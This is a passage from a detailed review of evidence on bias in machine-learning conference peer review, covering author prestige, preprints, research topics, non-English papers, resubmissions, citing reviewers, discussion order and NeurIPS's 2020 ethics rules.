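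Stelmakh and colleagues also objected that the reviewers who saw authors' names saw them while bidding. If lenient reviewers prefer to read famous authors, they will review more of those papers when the names are visible, and the scores will rise without any bias in the scoring. Software that matches papers to similar reviewers can create the same kind of imbalance. They also objected that the analysis treated one reviewer's several reviews as independent and assumed a particular mathematical link between quality and recommendations.

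Their alternative needs no measure of quality:

1. All reviewers bid without seeing names.
2. The organisers assign two reviewers to a paper and choose at random which of them will see the names.
3. The analysis keeps only the pairs who disagree about acceptance.
4. It compares how often the reviewer who saw the names was the favourable one, for papers by famous authors and for the rest.

If names have no effect, the two rates should be equal. The test uses only one review from each reviewer, so it needs a large conference. Stelmakh and colleagues took no position on whether the WSDM biases were real.

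Other experiments support the WSDM result and avoid its weakness by sending one paper to many reviewers under different names. In the largest, Huber and colleagues (2022) invited over 3,300 researchers to review the same article with a prominent author, a little-known author or no author named. *Causal inference with textual data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that prominence raised the acceptance rate by as much as six times. An orthopaedics journal found a smaller preference for prominent authors when it sent out a fabricated paper under the names of two past presidents of the field's American academy. A similar experiment on authors' countries and institutions in six disciplines was inconclusive.

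In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), Tim Pleskac and colleagues put 530 submissions to another conference through both blinded and unblinded review and found that showing authors' names helped senior co-authors. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, but part of that difference was random variation. None of these experiments took place at a machine-learning conference. Together they make it likely that reviewers favour famous authors when they know who wrote a paper, though the size of the effect at a conference such as NeurIPS is unknown.

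### Early studies of ICLR

ICLR has hidden authors' names since 2018, so any remaining favouritism there has to come from people learning authors' identities some other way. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) compared area chairs' decisions in 2020 on papers with equal average scores. Having an author at a top-ten university was associated with the same increase in the chance of acceptance as an extra 0.15 points of average score. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell accounted for most of this effect, and their papers did especially well if a preprint was online during review. Papers from Google had no such advantage, and papers from Microsoft did worse than their scores predicted. With so many institutions tested separately, a few such results would turn up by chance.

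Chen and colleagues found the opposite in 5,313 borderline papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2022. They matched each of 1,585 papers from higher-ranked institutions to a paper with nearly the same ratings, topic and year from a lower-ranked institution. ICLR accepted only the lower-ranked institution's paper in 218 pairs and only the higher-ranked institution's paper in 178. The odds ratio of acceptance for higher-ranked institutions was therefore 0.82, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Among papers with an average rating below 6, the ratio was 0.57, a much clearer result. A stricter comparison of the top fifth of papers with the rest gave an overall ratio of 0.83, which could easily be due to chance.

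The two studies define prestige differently. Tran and colleagues gave a paper credit for any author at a top-ten university. Chen and colleagues ranked institutions by past success at ICLR and averaged across all the authors' institutions. Area chairs may also have corrected for generous scores from reviewers who recognised the authors. However, Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern after removing papers with preprints.

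### Borderline papers from 2019 to 2026

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied more papers and registered most of their analysis in advance. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they estimated the average score at which ICLR accepted half of the papers, then kept the papers within half a standard deviation of that score, 10,416 in total. They measured prestige by whether any author worked at one of the top 25 computer science institutions. The records lack affiliations before 2021, so the prestige results cover only the later years.

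They split the papers into two halves and analysed each separately, holding research field, length and year constant. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers without a top-25 author less often than papers with one, by 0.5 percentage points in one half and 1.6 in the other. Without the adjustment for scores, the gaps were 1.7 and 3.2 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the disparity to the area chair's decision rather than the reviews, because the difference in review scores was not statistically significant. But even a small difference in scores can matter in the borderline range, where the acceptance rate climbs from 12% to 86% within one standard deviation. Reviewers scored papers without a top-25 author about 0.02 standard deviations lower, which would reduce their acceptance rate in that range by roughly 1.5 percentage points. The scores may therefore contribute as much to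 the total gap as the decisions do, although the score difference could reflect quality, bias or chance.

The equal-score gap is uncertain. There are too few yearly cohorts for reliable standard errors, so Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a permutation test. They shuffled the "top-25" labels among each year's papers 9,999 times and counted how often shuffling produced a gap as large as the real one. This happened 67% of the time in one half, 20% in the other and 27% in the two combined. By this stricter test, the 2021 to 2025 gap could easily be due to chance.

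The main evidence that the gap is real comes from ICLR 2026 data, which the researchers collected after registering their plan. Among 5,486 borderline papers the gap was 2.8 points, and only 3.3% of random arrangements matched it. This effect is small compared with the noise in the process. Even if none of these papers had a top-25 author, the gap would affect about 150 of them, while in simulations a second committee would replace nearly half of the 5,357 papers that ICLR accepted that year. A consistent gap still matters because small biases can accumulate into large disparities, as *The present and future of peer review* (2025) notes.

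The definition of prestige also matters. The university ranking excludes industrial laboratories, so a paper written entirely at Google counts as having no prestigious author. When Ibrahim and colleagues divided the top 25, universities ranked 11 to 25 had an advantage of 1.7 points over institutions outside the top 25, while the top ten had an advantage of only 0.5 points. If area chairs were responding to fame, the top ten should have had the larger advantage.

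### Do preprints give the authors away?

The gap appears mainly among papers whose authors could be identified from a preprint. When a preprint had appeared before the decision, papers without a top-25 author were 3.4 points less likely to be accepted at equal scores, compared with 0.2 points when none had appeared. If area chairs were only judging the text better than the reviewers had, they would have no reason to treat papers with and without preprints differently. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suspect that some area chairs recognise the authors and take their institution as a sign of quality. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule, since ICLR allows preprints and an area chair may have seen one months earlier.

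The main weakness of this comparison is that authors choose whether to post preprints. Researchers at leading universities might post their best work early while others post for different reasons, and the two groups of preprints would then differ in ways that the scores don't measure. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not include this comparison among the tests they registered for their main conclusions.

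A second difficulty is that few people seem to see any given preprint. In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked ICML 2021 reviewers whether they had come across their assigned papers outside the review process. For papers with a preprint, 8.4% of the answers were yes. If one ICLR area chair in ten knew who the authors were, they would need to favour top institutions by about 32 points to produce an extra gap of 3.2 points overall. If a third knew, 10 points would be enough. So either area chairs know the authors more often than that survey suggests, or the few who know are strongly swayed, or something else about papers with preprints explains part of the gap.

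Two other studies give the preprint explanation little support. Rastogi and colleagues found that papers from higher-ranked institutions were more likely to be accepted at ICML 2021, but the correlation was no stronger for papers with a preprint (0.11) than for those without one (0.16). They did not adjust for review scores. In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used ICLR data from 2018 to 2022. They estimated that posting a preprint before review may slightly raise a paper's chances of acceptance, and that the benefit does not differ significantly between more and less cited authors or between higher- and lower-ranked institutions. They used later citations to adjust for differences in paper quality, which works only if early posting does not itself increase citations.

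### How the outcome test works

Papers with equal scores may still differ in quality, as in the WSDM experiment, and an area chair who reads them carefully may notice the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to distinguish this from a double standard by looking at what happened to the papers afterwards.

Suppose an area chair accepts papers from leading universities if their quality is at least 5, but papers from other institutions only if it is at least 6. The weakest accepted papers from other institutions will then be better than the weakest accepted ones from leading universities. The rejected papers from other institutions will include some with a quality between 5 and 6, which would have been accepted from a leading university. If there is a double standard, the disadvantaged group's papers should therefore do better later on, among both accepted and rejected papers.

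The average quality of accepted papers can mislead, however. Suppose the accepted papers from leading universities have qualities of 5, 6 and 9, and the others have 6, 6 and 7. The leading universities have the higher average (6.7 against 6.3) even though the others had to meet a higher standard. Economists call this infra-marginality, because the average includes papers that were far from the acceptance threshold. Looking only at borderline papers reduces the problem but does not remove it.

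Ibrahim and colleagues therefore adapted a test by Gaebler and Goel (2025) that combines two comparisons:

1. Compare the groups' acceptance rates at equal scores.
2. Compare the later success of the accepted papers, again at equal scores.
3. Do the same for the rejected papers, as supporting evidence.
4. Conclude that one group faced a higher bar only if it was accepted less often and its papers then did better.

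The original test is valid if a higher score means a better paper in the same way for both groups. In that case, at least one of the two comparisons gives the right direction, so the result is strong evidence if they agree and inconclusive if they disagree.

Later success has no single measure, so the researchers used five: citations over three years, a "disruption" index based on whether later papers cite the work without citing its sources, two measures of novelty, and, for rejected papers, the standing of the venue that eventually published them. They adjusted citations for how often the authors had been cited before. They found a later record for about 70% of the rejected papers. They compared groups by prestige, country and gender, using four measures for accepted papers and all five for rejected ones, for a total of 27 tests.

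None of the 27 tests produced the combination of results that would indicate a higher bar for papers without a top-25 author. These papers later received slightly fewer citations than the others, by 0.07 standard deviations among accepted papers and 0.10 among rejected ones. A double standard would have produced the opposite differences. The test for accepted papers could have detected a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, so it would have found a large effect on citations. Ten of the 27 tests gave no usable margin of error, mostly where there was little data.

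### Why the result does not clear the area chairs

An area chair could treat institutions unequally and still pass this test. In another invented example, papers from leading universities have an average quality of 5.0, others average 4.6, and review scores are half signal and half noise. The best guess about a paper's quality is then halfway between its score and its group's average. An area chair who wants an expected quality of 4.9 will accept a leading university's paper with a score of 4.8, but require 5.2 from anyone else. The papers at the two cutoffs are equally good on average, so their later success shows no double standard, even though authors from lesser-known universities need a score 0.4 points higher.

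Economists call this statistical discrimination. The area chair's guess may be accurate for the group, but it puts anyone who writes an unusually good paper at a disadvantage because it is based on the average of other people's papers. Double-blind review exists to prevent this, whether or not the guess is accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues consider statistical discrimination one explanation that fits all their results, but acknowledge that they cannot show that any area chair engaged in it.

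The outcomes could also hide a real double standard. Fame attracts citations, so an unfairly treated paper may be better than one by a famous author and still get fewer citations. The adjustment for earlier citations corrects for only part of this advantage. The standing of the eventual venue has the same problem. Rejected papers without a top-25 author ended up in lower-ranked venues than the extent of their revisions would predict, perhaps because their authors had fewer resources for trying again.

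### Country and gender

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the same comparisons by country and gender. They used a common division of countries into WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and all others. For gender, which they inferred from names, they counted any team with at least one woman. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often area chairs accepted each group's papers at equal scores.

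| Group | First half | Second half | With preprint | Without preprint | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No top-25 institution | −0.5 | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| Non-WEIRD country | +0.7 | +0.2 | −2.6 | +1.8 | −1.5 |
| At least one female author | +2.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 | no clear gap |

Papers from non-WEIRD countries did no worse than others overall from 2019 to 2025. They did worse at ICLR 2026, but the gap could be due to chance, since 23% of random arrangements produced one as large. As with prestige, they did worse where a preprint revealed the authors. Their accepted papers also got slightly more citations than others with equal scores. That alone would suggest they faced a higher bar, but area chairs had not accepted them less often, so the combined test is inconclusive.

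The results for women change direction between the two halves, and preprints make no difference. Tran and colleagues had found that ICLR 2020 accepted 23.5% of papers with a female first author and 27.1% of papers with a male first author. The women's papers had slightly lower review scores, though the difference was not quite significant, and area chairs treated men and women alike when their papers had equal scores. Choice of topic did not explain the lower acceptance rate, but other differences between the papers might.

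Gender bias at these conferences remains unproven, but the data are too weak to rule out a modest effect. Counting teams with any female author dilutes any effect that depends on the first author's gender, and guessing gender from names is less accurate for some countries than for others.

### What double-blind review achieves

Hiding authors' names from reviewers removes the most direct route for favouritism, and there is some evidence that it works. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021), Sun and colleagues examined 5,027 ICLR submissions and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly after the conference switched to double-blind review in 2018. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because other things about the conference changed over the same period.

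*Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) explains that removing authors' names helped less than the researchers had hoped, and that reviewers disagreed with each other more without them. The increase in disagreement is what one would expect if reviewers had been relying on the same famous names, so it may not be a drawback.

Double-blind review requires authors to strip identifying details from their papers, and *Open up* (2020) notes that reviewers find it harder to judge how far a paper goes beyond the authors' earlier work. Both drawbacks seem modest compared with the bias that the experiments found when reviewers could see authors' names.

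Hiding authors' names from reviewers does not fully conceal who wrote a paper. In an anonymous survey of ICML 2021 reviewers by Rastogi and colleagues, 36% of respondents said they had deliberately searched for an assigned paper online. Only 16% of reviewers responded, and those who had searched may have been less willing to reply. More than a third of that year's submissions were online before the end of the review process. Authors at higher-ranked institutions were more likely to post preprints, and reviewers had come across preprints from the top ten ranks 10.9% of the time, against 7.2% for the rest.

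Many reviewers still do not know whose paper they are reading. Rastogi and colleagues cite a study of three double-blind conferences that asked reviewers to guess the authors. Reviewers made no guess in 70% to 86% of reviews, but most of the guesses they did make named at least one author correctly. Reviewers therefore correctly identified an author in at most about a quarter of reviews, though some may have had guesses they did not report.

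### Embargoes and other ways to protect anonymity

A conference can try to keep authors anonymous by restricting preprints. By 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics had barred authors from posting or discussing a submission online from one month before the deadline until the end of review. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, allowed preprints but banned authors from advertising them on social media over a similar period.

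The ICML figures suggest that a one-month embargo would miss many of the preprints that reviewers see. Of the 1,934 submissions with preprints, 918 had been posted in the month before the deadline and 1,016 earlier. Reviewers had seen the two groups about equally often (8.1% and 8.6%). Some authors would also have responded to an embargo by posting earlier. A ban that covered older preprints as well would close this gap, but authors would then have to withhold finished work until a conference accepted it, which could take several rounds. In the meantime, other researchers could not use the results, and a competitor might publish them first.

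That is a serious drawback when the benefit is so uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues found a prestige gap mainly among papers with preprints, but Elazar and colleagues found no sign that posting early helps well-known authors more than others.

Another option is to hide names from everyone who makes a decision, including the person who weighs the reviews. Journals call this triple-blind or triple-anonymous review. *The Peer Review Process* (2024) reports that it takes even more administrative work than double-blind review and that few journals use it, so its effects are hard to assess. At a conference, someone would still have to see the names to investigate undeclared conflicts of interest. Area chairs would no longer see names in the submission system, but they could still recognise a paper from its preprint.

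Other measures would take less effort. Rastogi and colleagues found that in 2021 ICML had no clear policy on reviewers searching for their assigned papers, and recommended that conferences adopt one, as NeurIPS has. They also suggest that authors use a different title and a reworded abstract for the submitted version to make accidental discovery less likely.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose anonymous preprints, which would let authors share their results immediately and add their names after the decision. This would also help to show whether area chairs are responding to the authors or to the work. Authors would lose some publicity while their names were withheld, and this may matter most to researchers who are not yet well known.

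## What else about a paper shifts its scores?

Even when authors' names are hidden, reviewers can see a paper's topic, the languages it studies, the work it cites and sometimes its history of rejection. The largest study of these factors examined topic, but the evidence that topic changes decisions is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

### The same score in different research areas

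Between 2021 and 2026, ICLR accepted 46% of papers on radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs, and 18% of papers on recognition. These were the highest and lowest acceptance rates among the 146 topics that Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*. They used software to assign 50,289 ICLR papers to topics based on their titles and abstracts, and a paper could belong to several topics.

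Acceptance rates may differ between topics because their papers differ in quality, so Xu and colleagues compared papers with similar average scores. They calculated each topic's acceptance rate among papers within 0.125 points of a given score, such as 5.0. If papers with the same score had the same chance of acceptance in every topic, these rates would differ only by random variation. For scores near 5 in 2026, the median gap between two topics was 6.18 percentage points, and the topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles of acceptance rate were 15.29 percentage points apart.

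Some of this is probably chance, because these figures include no allowance for sampling error. Suppose two topics each have 50 papers in the band, the minimum in the study's main comparison, and every paper has a 30% chance of acceptance. The median gap between their acceptance rates would still be

**0.67 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) = 6.2 percentage points**

With 200 papers in each topic, it would be 3.1 points. The typical real difference is therefore probably smaller than 6 points, and could be much smaller. The 2026 scores also come from a disrupted year. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reports that someone released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs during the discussion period, and that threats and attempts at collusion left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores.

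Over all six years, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates at a score near 5 averaged 52.6%, while the five lowest averaged 6.6%, an eightfold difference. Xu and colleagues describe this as the observed maximum, not a typical effect. Picking the extremes of 55 topics exaggerates the difference, and combining the years probably does too. Median scores in the twenty topics they examined most closely fell by about a point between 2025 and 2026, while ICLR's acceptance rate fell only from 32.2% to 28.5%. A paper scoring 5 therefore had a much better chance of acceptance in 2026. A topic with most of its papers in that year would show a higher acceptance rate at 5.0 than a topic with most of its papers in earlier years, even if area chairs treated the two alike.

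The study's joint test avoids both problems. It considers all 146 topics at once and gives each year its own relation between score and acceptance:

**log-odds of acceptance = curve for that year's scores + effects of the paper's topics**

Xu and colleagues fitted this model to 48,800 papers with and without the topic effects and measured how much the topics improved the fit. The improvement was 180.4, on a scale where irrelevant topics would average 146 and would reach 180.4 about 3% of the time. The result hardly changed when they also accounted for reviewers' confidence, their disagreement, the length of their reviews and their exchanges with authors. Topic probably does help predict decisions even when the score is known, but this is modest evidence for a sample of nearly 50,000 papers, and it doesn't support the idea that eightfold differences are common.

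### Are fashionable topics easier to publish?

Xu and colleagues also compared ten fast-growing topics with ten established ones that were shrinking or growing slowly. Each fast-growing topic had at most five papers in 2023, at least 30 in 2025 and at least 50 in 2026. One example is test-time scaling, which gives a model more computation when it answers a question. The established topics include graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections.

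| | Accepted, 2025 | Accepted, 2026 | Median score, 2025 | Median score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten emerging topics | 40.5% | 32.5% | 5.46 | 4.29 |
| Ten established topics | 27.5% | 24.6% | 4.97 | 4.22 |
| All ICLR papers | 32.2% | 28.5% | | |

In 2025 the emerging topics also had higher scores, which could account for much of their advantage. In 2026 the median scores were nearly equal, but the gap in acceptance rates was still 7.9 points. That looks more like a preference for new topics among area chairs. However, ICLR accepts fewer than a third of papers, and two topics with the same median can have very different numbers of papers that score that high.

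Selection also complicates the comparison. Topics were classed as emerging because they kept growing until 2026, and authors may have moved into them because ICLR had just accepted so many papers there. Leading research groups may also enter new areas first. Test-time scaling grew from 34 papers in 2025 to 323 in 2026, while its acceptance rate fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. Weaker papers arriving later, a fading novelty advantage, or luck in the small 2025 sample could explain the fall.

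A separate comparison puts each year's scores on a common scale and estimates the score at which a topic's papers have an even chance of acceptance. Among 278 topics, that score was lowest for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps (4.94), and highest for activation functions, a basic component of neural networks (5.75). Conference organisers could reasonably suspect from this evidence that fashionable work has an advantage, but they could not say how large it is.

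There is even less evidence about work on social questions. Xu and colleagues report that papers labelled "societal/fairness" were among the most disadvantaged, along with papers under two other labels that also appeared only in 2024. They warn that unclear definitions may partly explain this. ICLR's list of topics combined fairness, safety and privacy under one entry, "societal considerations", so the label probably covered both technical work on protecting data and papers about social justice. One year's low acceptance rate for such a mixture is weak evidence of how reviewers respond to moral or political content.

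### Different standards or unfair treatment?

Area chairs may have good reasons to treat the same score differently in different research areas. A theorist judges proofs while an experimentalist judges the breadth of the tests, so a 5 from one need not mean the same as a 5 from the other. If reviewers in one area score harshly, an area chair who accepts papers there at lower scores is correcting a bias, and on this view it would be unfair to hold those papers to the same scores as papers in other areas.

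Xu and colleagues accept much of this argument. They neither claim that papers with equal scores are equally good nor want every area to have the same acceptance rate. They object that ICLR uses one scale for everyone while area chairs interpret it differently without recording how. As a result, neither outsiders nor the program chairs can tell a justified correction from prejudice.

Xu and colleagues also tested two simple explanations for the differences between areas. Putting every area's scores on the same scale left 79% of the spread, so the differences don't come only from how high and how widely reviewers in each area scored. In topics where papers needed higher overall scores, they also needed higher marks for both soundness and contribution. If area chairs in some topics had demanded more soundness and accepted less originality, or the reverse, one requirement would have been higher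 and the other lower. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that neither test rules out subtler differences in standards.

Xu and colleagues make a persuasive case for transparency, but they do not establish bias. They recommend that conferences publish acceptance rates by area and score, which ICLR could do from its existing records. Authors might then relabel weak papers to fit a favoured area. Xu and colleagues reply that authors already choose labels strategically, and that open incentives are better than hidden ones. The organisers would also need to publish margins of error, or authors would act on differences that are only noise.

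### The ACL 2023 reversal

Reviewers may also undervalue a type of work because they would not do it themselves. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) tried to prevent this at its 2023 conference on computer processing of human language. *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) describes how authors stated their paper's area, its type of contribution and the languages it studied, and reviewers stated which of these they wanted to review. Software then assigned reviewers to match as many of the three as possible. About 85% of reviews came from someone who had expressed interest in the paper's type of contribution.

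Xu and colleagues report that earlier work had found unusual types of paper at a disadvantage in the field. At ACL 2023, however, most of these types did better than the standard engineering experiment. The table includes acceptances to both the main conference and Findings, a companion publication for sound papers.

| Type of contribution | Share of submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of earlier work | 2% | 66% |
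| Theory | 4% | 57% |
| Software and trained models | 12% | 57% |
| Efficiency | 10% | 50% |
| Methods for settings with few resources | 18% | 50% |
| Engineering experiment | 62% | 47% |
| Survey | 2% | 44% |

Papers on efficiency had no track of their own, but ACL (2023) described them as "at least as welcome as mainstream performance-oriented work".

Rogers and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of this is due to the matching, since interest in such work may have grown anyway. Their data give some reason to doubt that the matching contributed much, because reviewers who had asked for a paper's type of contribution gave nearly the same distribution of soundness scores as reviewers who had not. The reviewers who had asked had 1.18 times the odds of revising a review repeatedly or joining the discussion, but this difference was barely statistically significant.

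The chairs told reviewers to expect less from short papers, defined soundness separately for them and set separate acceptance quotas. The main conference still accepted only 16.5% of short papers, against 23.5% of long ones, mainly because reviewers had scored the short papers lower. Matching reviewers to papers by contribution type is promising but unproven, and a conference could test it by using it for only a random subset of submissions.

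### Papers on languages other than English

Much natural language processing research studies English and presents its results as if they applied to language in general. A paper on Korean is more likely to have to explain why it studies Korean. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) looked for reviewer comments that treat a paper's choice of language as a fault or a merit in itself. For example, one reviewer suggested that a paper explicitly limited to Korean should also test its method on Japanese. Another praised a paper for covering a neglected language but didn't discuss the paper's methods.

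The researchers started with 529 passages from real reviews. At least three specialists labelled each passage. They had access to the full paper because the same request can be fair or unfair depending on what the paper claims. For example, a request for more languages is fair if the paper claims that its method works for all languages. The researchers compared six language models on the labelled passages and used the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to examine 15,645 reviews from six venues.

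| Languages studied | Reviews | Any biased comment | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 45 (0.37%) | 43 | 2 |
| One other language | 676 | 100 (14.79%) | 71 | 31 |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 80 (4.2%) | 51 | 31 |

Biased comments were 40 times as common in reviews of papers on a single language other than English. The ratio was about 30 for negative comments alone. Chinese, which had far more reviews than any other language except English, had a rate of 10.5%. In two-thirds of the negative comments on single-language papers, reviewers demanded that the results generalise to other languages, though the authors had never claimed they would. In the rest, reviewers dismissed the work as useful to too few people, treated English as the required standard, or asked why the authors had chosen the language.

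The definition may account for part of the ratio. A paper on English often presents its method as general, and a reviewer who then asks for other languages is making a fair criticism. The same request counts as biased if a paper on Korean limits its claims to Korean. The model also read only the title, abstract and review, so it could miss claims made elsewhere in the paper. The true rate would be higher, though, if biased reviews led to rejections, because most public reviews are of accepted papers. Papers on particular languages also tend to present datasets, which attract more of these comments than new methods do.

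Barkhordar and colleagues measured comments, not scores or decisions, and an area chair can ignore an unreasonable request. At ACL 2023, Rogers and colleagues found no significant difference in outcomes between papers that studied only English and those that studied other languages. However, the conference had tried to find reviewers who knew the languages, and succeeded for 64% of the relevant reviews. Reviewers who did not know the language gave passing marks for soundness about 11 percentage points less often, but were slightly more likely to report high confidence. Authors also complained less about reviewers who knew the language, although this result depended on which statistical test was used.

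Organisers could therefore recruit reviewers by language and tell them to judge a paper against the claims it makes. Barkhordar and colleagues also suggest having a model flag suspect comments for an area chair to check, but even the specialists disagreed on borderline cases.

### Telling reviewers about an earlier rejection

Several conferences have asked authors to disclose whether another conference had rejected their paper, so that new reviewers can see what has changed. In 2020 IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, required authors to put the old reviews at the front of the submission. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether knowing about a rejection in itself leads reviewers to give lower scores.

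The experiment ran alongside reviewer recruitment for ICML 2020. Students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities, each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers, and those who did well would be invited to review for the conference. Each paper had a short checklist on its first page, which for a random half of the participants included a statement that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper. The participants did not know that the exercise was also testing the effect of this statement.

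The 65 reviewers who saw the statement scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the 68 who did not (95% range 0.24 to 1.30). In a permutation test, a difference this large appeared in 3.6% of the shuffles. On five-point scales, the reviewers who saw the statement gave marks that were 0.46 lower for quality, 0.44 lower for clarity and 0.36 lower for significance. Their marks for originality were 0.21 lower, which could be chance.

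This study gives the clearest evidence of bias in this section because both groups read the same papers, but it is small and covers only beginners who scored papers without discussion. Beginners still matter, since about 35% of the ICML 2020 reviewers were relatively junior volunteers and every submission had at least one of them. If one of a paper's three reviewers lowers their score by 0.78 points, the average falls by 0.26, which can matter near the acceptance cutoff.

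An earlier rejection is only weak evidence about a paper's quality, so it is a weak reason for the lower score. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, each committee accepted 15% of the papers that the other rejected, compared with 23% of all papers. The authors may also have fixed the paper's faults since the rejection, and the new reviewer can judge the paper itself.

Resubmission bias also makes noise in reviewing more harmful, because an unlucky rejection at one conference can lower a paper's scores at the next. Reviewers can easily find earlier rejections in ICLR's public archive. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that organisers who want to use old reviews should hide them until the new reviewers have formed their own opinions. At ACL 2023, attaching earlier reviews was optional and only 243 submissions included them. Previous submission had no significant effect on the outcome.

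### Citing the reviewer's own work

Researchers sometimes advise each other to cite likely reviewers. Nobody can randomly assign the references in real submissions, so Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, compared reviewers of the same paper. They used submissions to ICML 2020 and to the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) that had at least one reviewer whose work the authors cited and one whose work they did not. Subtracting one reviewer's score from another's removes the paper's quality, which is the same for both:

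**difference in scores = effect of the citation + differences between the reviewers + random error**

The researchers adjusted for differences in expertise, seniority and interest in the paper. They used the scores from before the rebuttal, when reviewers had not yet influenced each other.

| Conference and method | Papers | Increase in score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC 2021, statistical adjustment | 283 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
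| ICML 2020, statistical adjustment | 1,031 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML 2020, closely matched reviewers | 60 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

The third analysis requires fewer assumptions about how reviewers choose scores because it compares only reviewers with matching characteristics, but it includes few papers and has a wide margin of error.

An uncited reviewer may have a good reason for a low score if the paper omits relevant work. This seems to be rare. At EC, reviewers complained of missing references in 110 relevant cases, and a manual check found only three in which the omission of the reviewer's own work justified a lower score. A check of 63 uncited reviewers at ICML also found three such cases. The researchers removed the cases they found, but such cases still account for an estimated 5% of uncited reviewers in the larger ICML analysis.

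Authors cite people who share their approach, and a cited reviewer may sincerely value a line of research that an equally expert, uncited reviewer considers unpromising. The adjustments do not account for that difference, so the higher scores may partly reflect shared taste. If so, papers that build on the work of people in the reviewer pool would still have an advantage, but adding a few flattering references would raise scores by less than the measured effect.

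An extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11% on average. The expected gain of 0.23 points from citing a reviewer would therefore move it up about 2.5%, which is small for one paper but gives authors an incentive to pad their references. Organisers cannot simply avoid cited reviewers, because a citation is also a good sign that a reviewer knows the subject. EC assigned more cited reviewers in 2021, partly for their expertise and partly to enlarge the study. Assigning a mixture of cited and uncited reviewers would limit the effect without giving up that expertise.

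### Does the first speaker sway the discussion?

Psychologists have found that the first proposal in a group discussion often has undue influence. If this happened in peer review, a paper's acceptance might depend on whether its supporter or its critic spoke first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested for this effect in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, using 1,544 borderline ICML 2020 papers whose reviewers disagreed.

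For 755 randomly chosen papers, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion, with a two-day head start before they asked the most negative reviewer to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. If they had invited only the first reviewer, one group of papers would have had more supporters taking part and the other more critics.

Not everyone complied with the requests, but enough did for a fair test. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The original scores of the reviewers who opened discussions averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on the six-point scale.

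ICML accepted 21% of the papers whose supporter was asked to start the discussion and 25% of those in the other group. If the first speaker had swayed the others, the first group should have had the higher acceptance rate, and a gap this large could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the request runs from an 8-point drop in the acceptance rate to a 1-point rise. The requests changed who spoke first in only about 44% of cases, so by the same margin of error, actually having a supporter start could raise the acceptance rate by a little over 2 points at most.

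The average score barely changed in either group. Reviewers who opened the discussion and their colleagues moved towards each other, and disagreement shrank by about the same amount whichever side had started. Everyone had already written a review, which may explain why the first comment had less influence than in groups that meet with no fixed opinions.

The experiment compared only the two most extreme reviewers, and area chairs later classed just 30% of the papers as borderline, so there could still be a small effect on the closest decisions. The experiment also does not show whether discussion improves decisions, since both groups had one. A rule about who speaks first is unlikely to make much difference, so area chairs can let whichever reviewer is ready begin.

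## Why might ideological content add further bias?

Some papers raise moral or political questions, and some review criteria cover them. A reviewer's opinion of the police may affect their score for a paper on predicting crime, however good the mathematics is. If most reviewers shared that opinion, they would misjudge the same papers in the same direction, so adding reviewers would not correct the error. This mechanism is plausible, and a few psychology experiments support parts of it, but there appears to be no comparable experiment at a machine-learning conference.

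### The 2020 rule

The debate began when NeurIPS changed its rules. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to state the potential broader impact of their work, both good and bad. It also allowed the conference to reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", giving as examples work that creates or reinforces unfair bias and work whose primary purpose is harm or injury.

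Only the second rule could get a paper rejected by itself. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) promised not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, and it let authors with very theoretical work write that the topic did not apply. Reviewers had to check only whether the statement was adequate. The computer scientist Brent Hecht, whose guidance the conference recommended, advised that judging a paper's impacts was not a reviewer's job.

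Ethics review worked differently:

1. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), each reviewer said whether the paper raised potential ethical concerns, and scored the paper independently of that answer.
2. If the area chair shared the concern, reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning examined the paper.
3. The paper then needed a positive assessment from them as well, as the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020).

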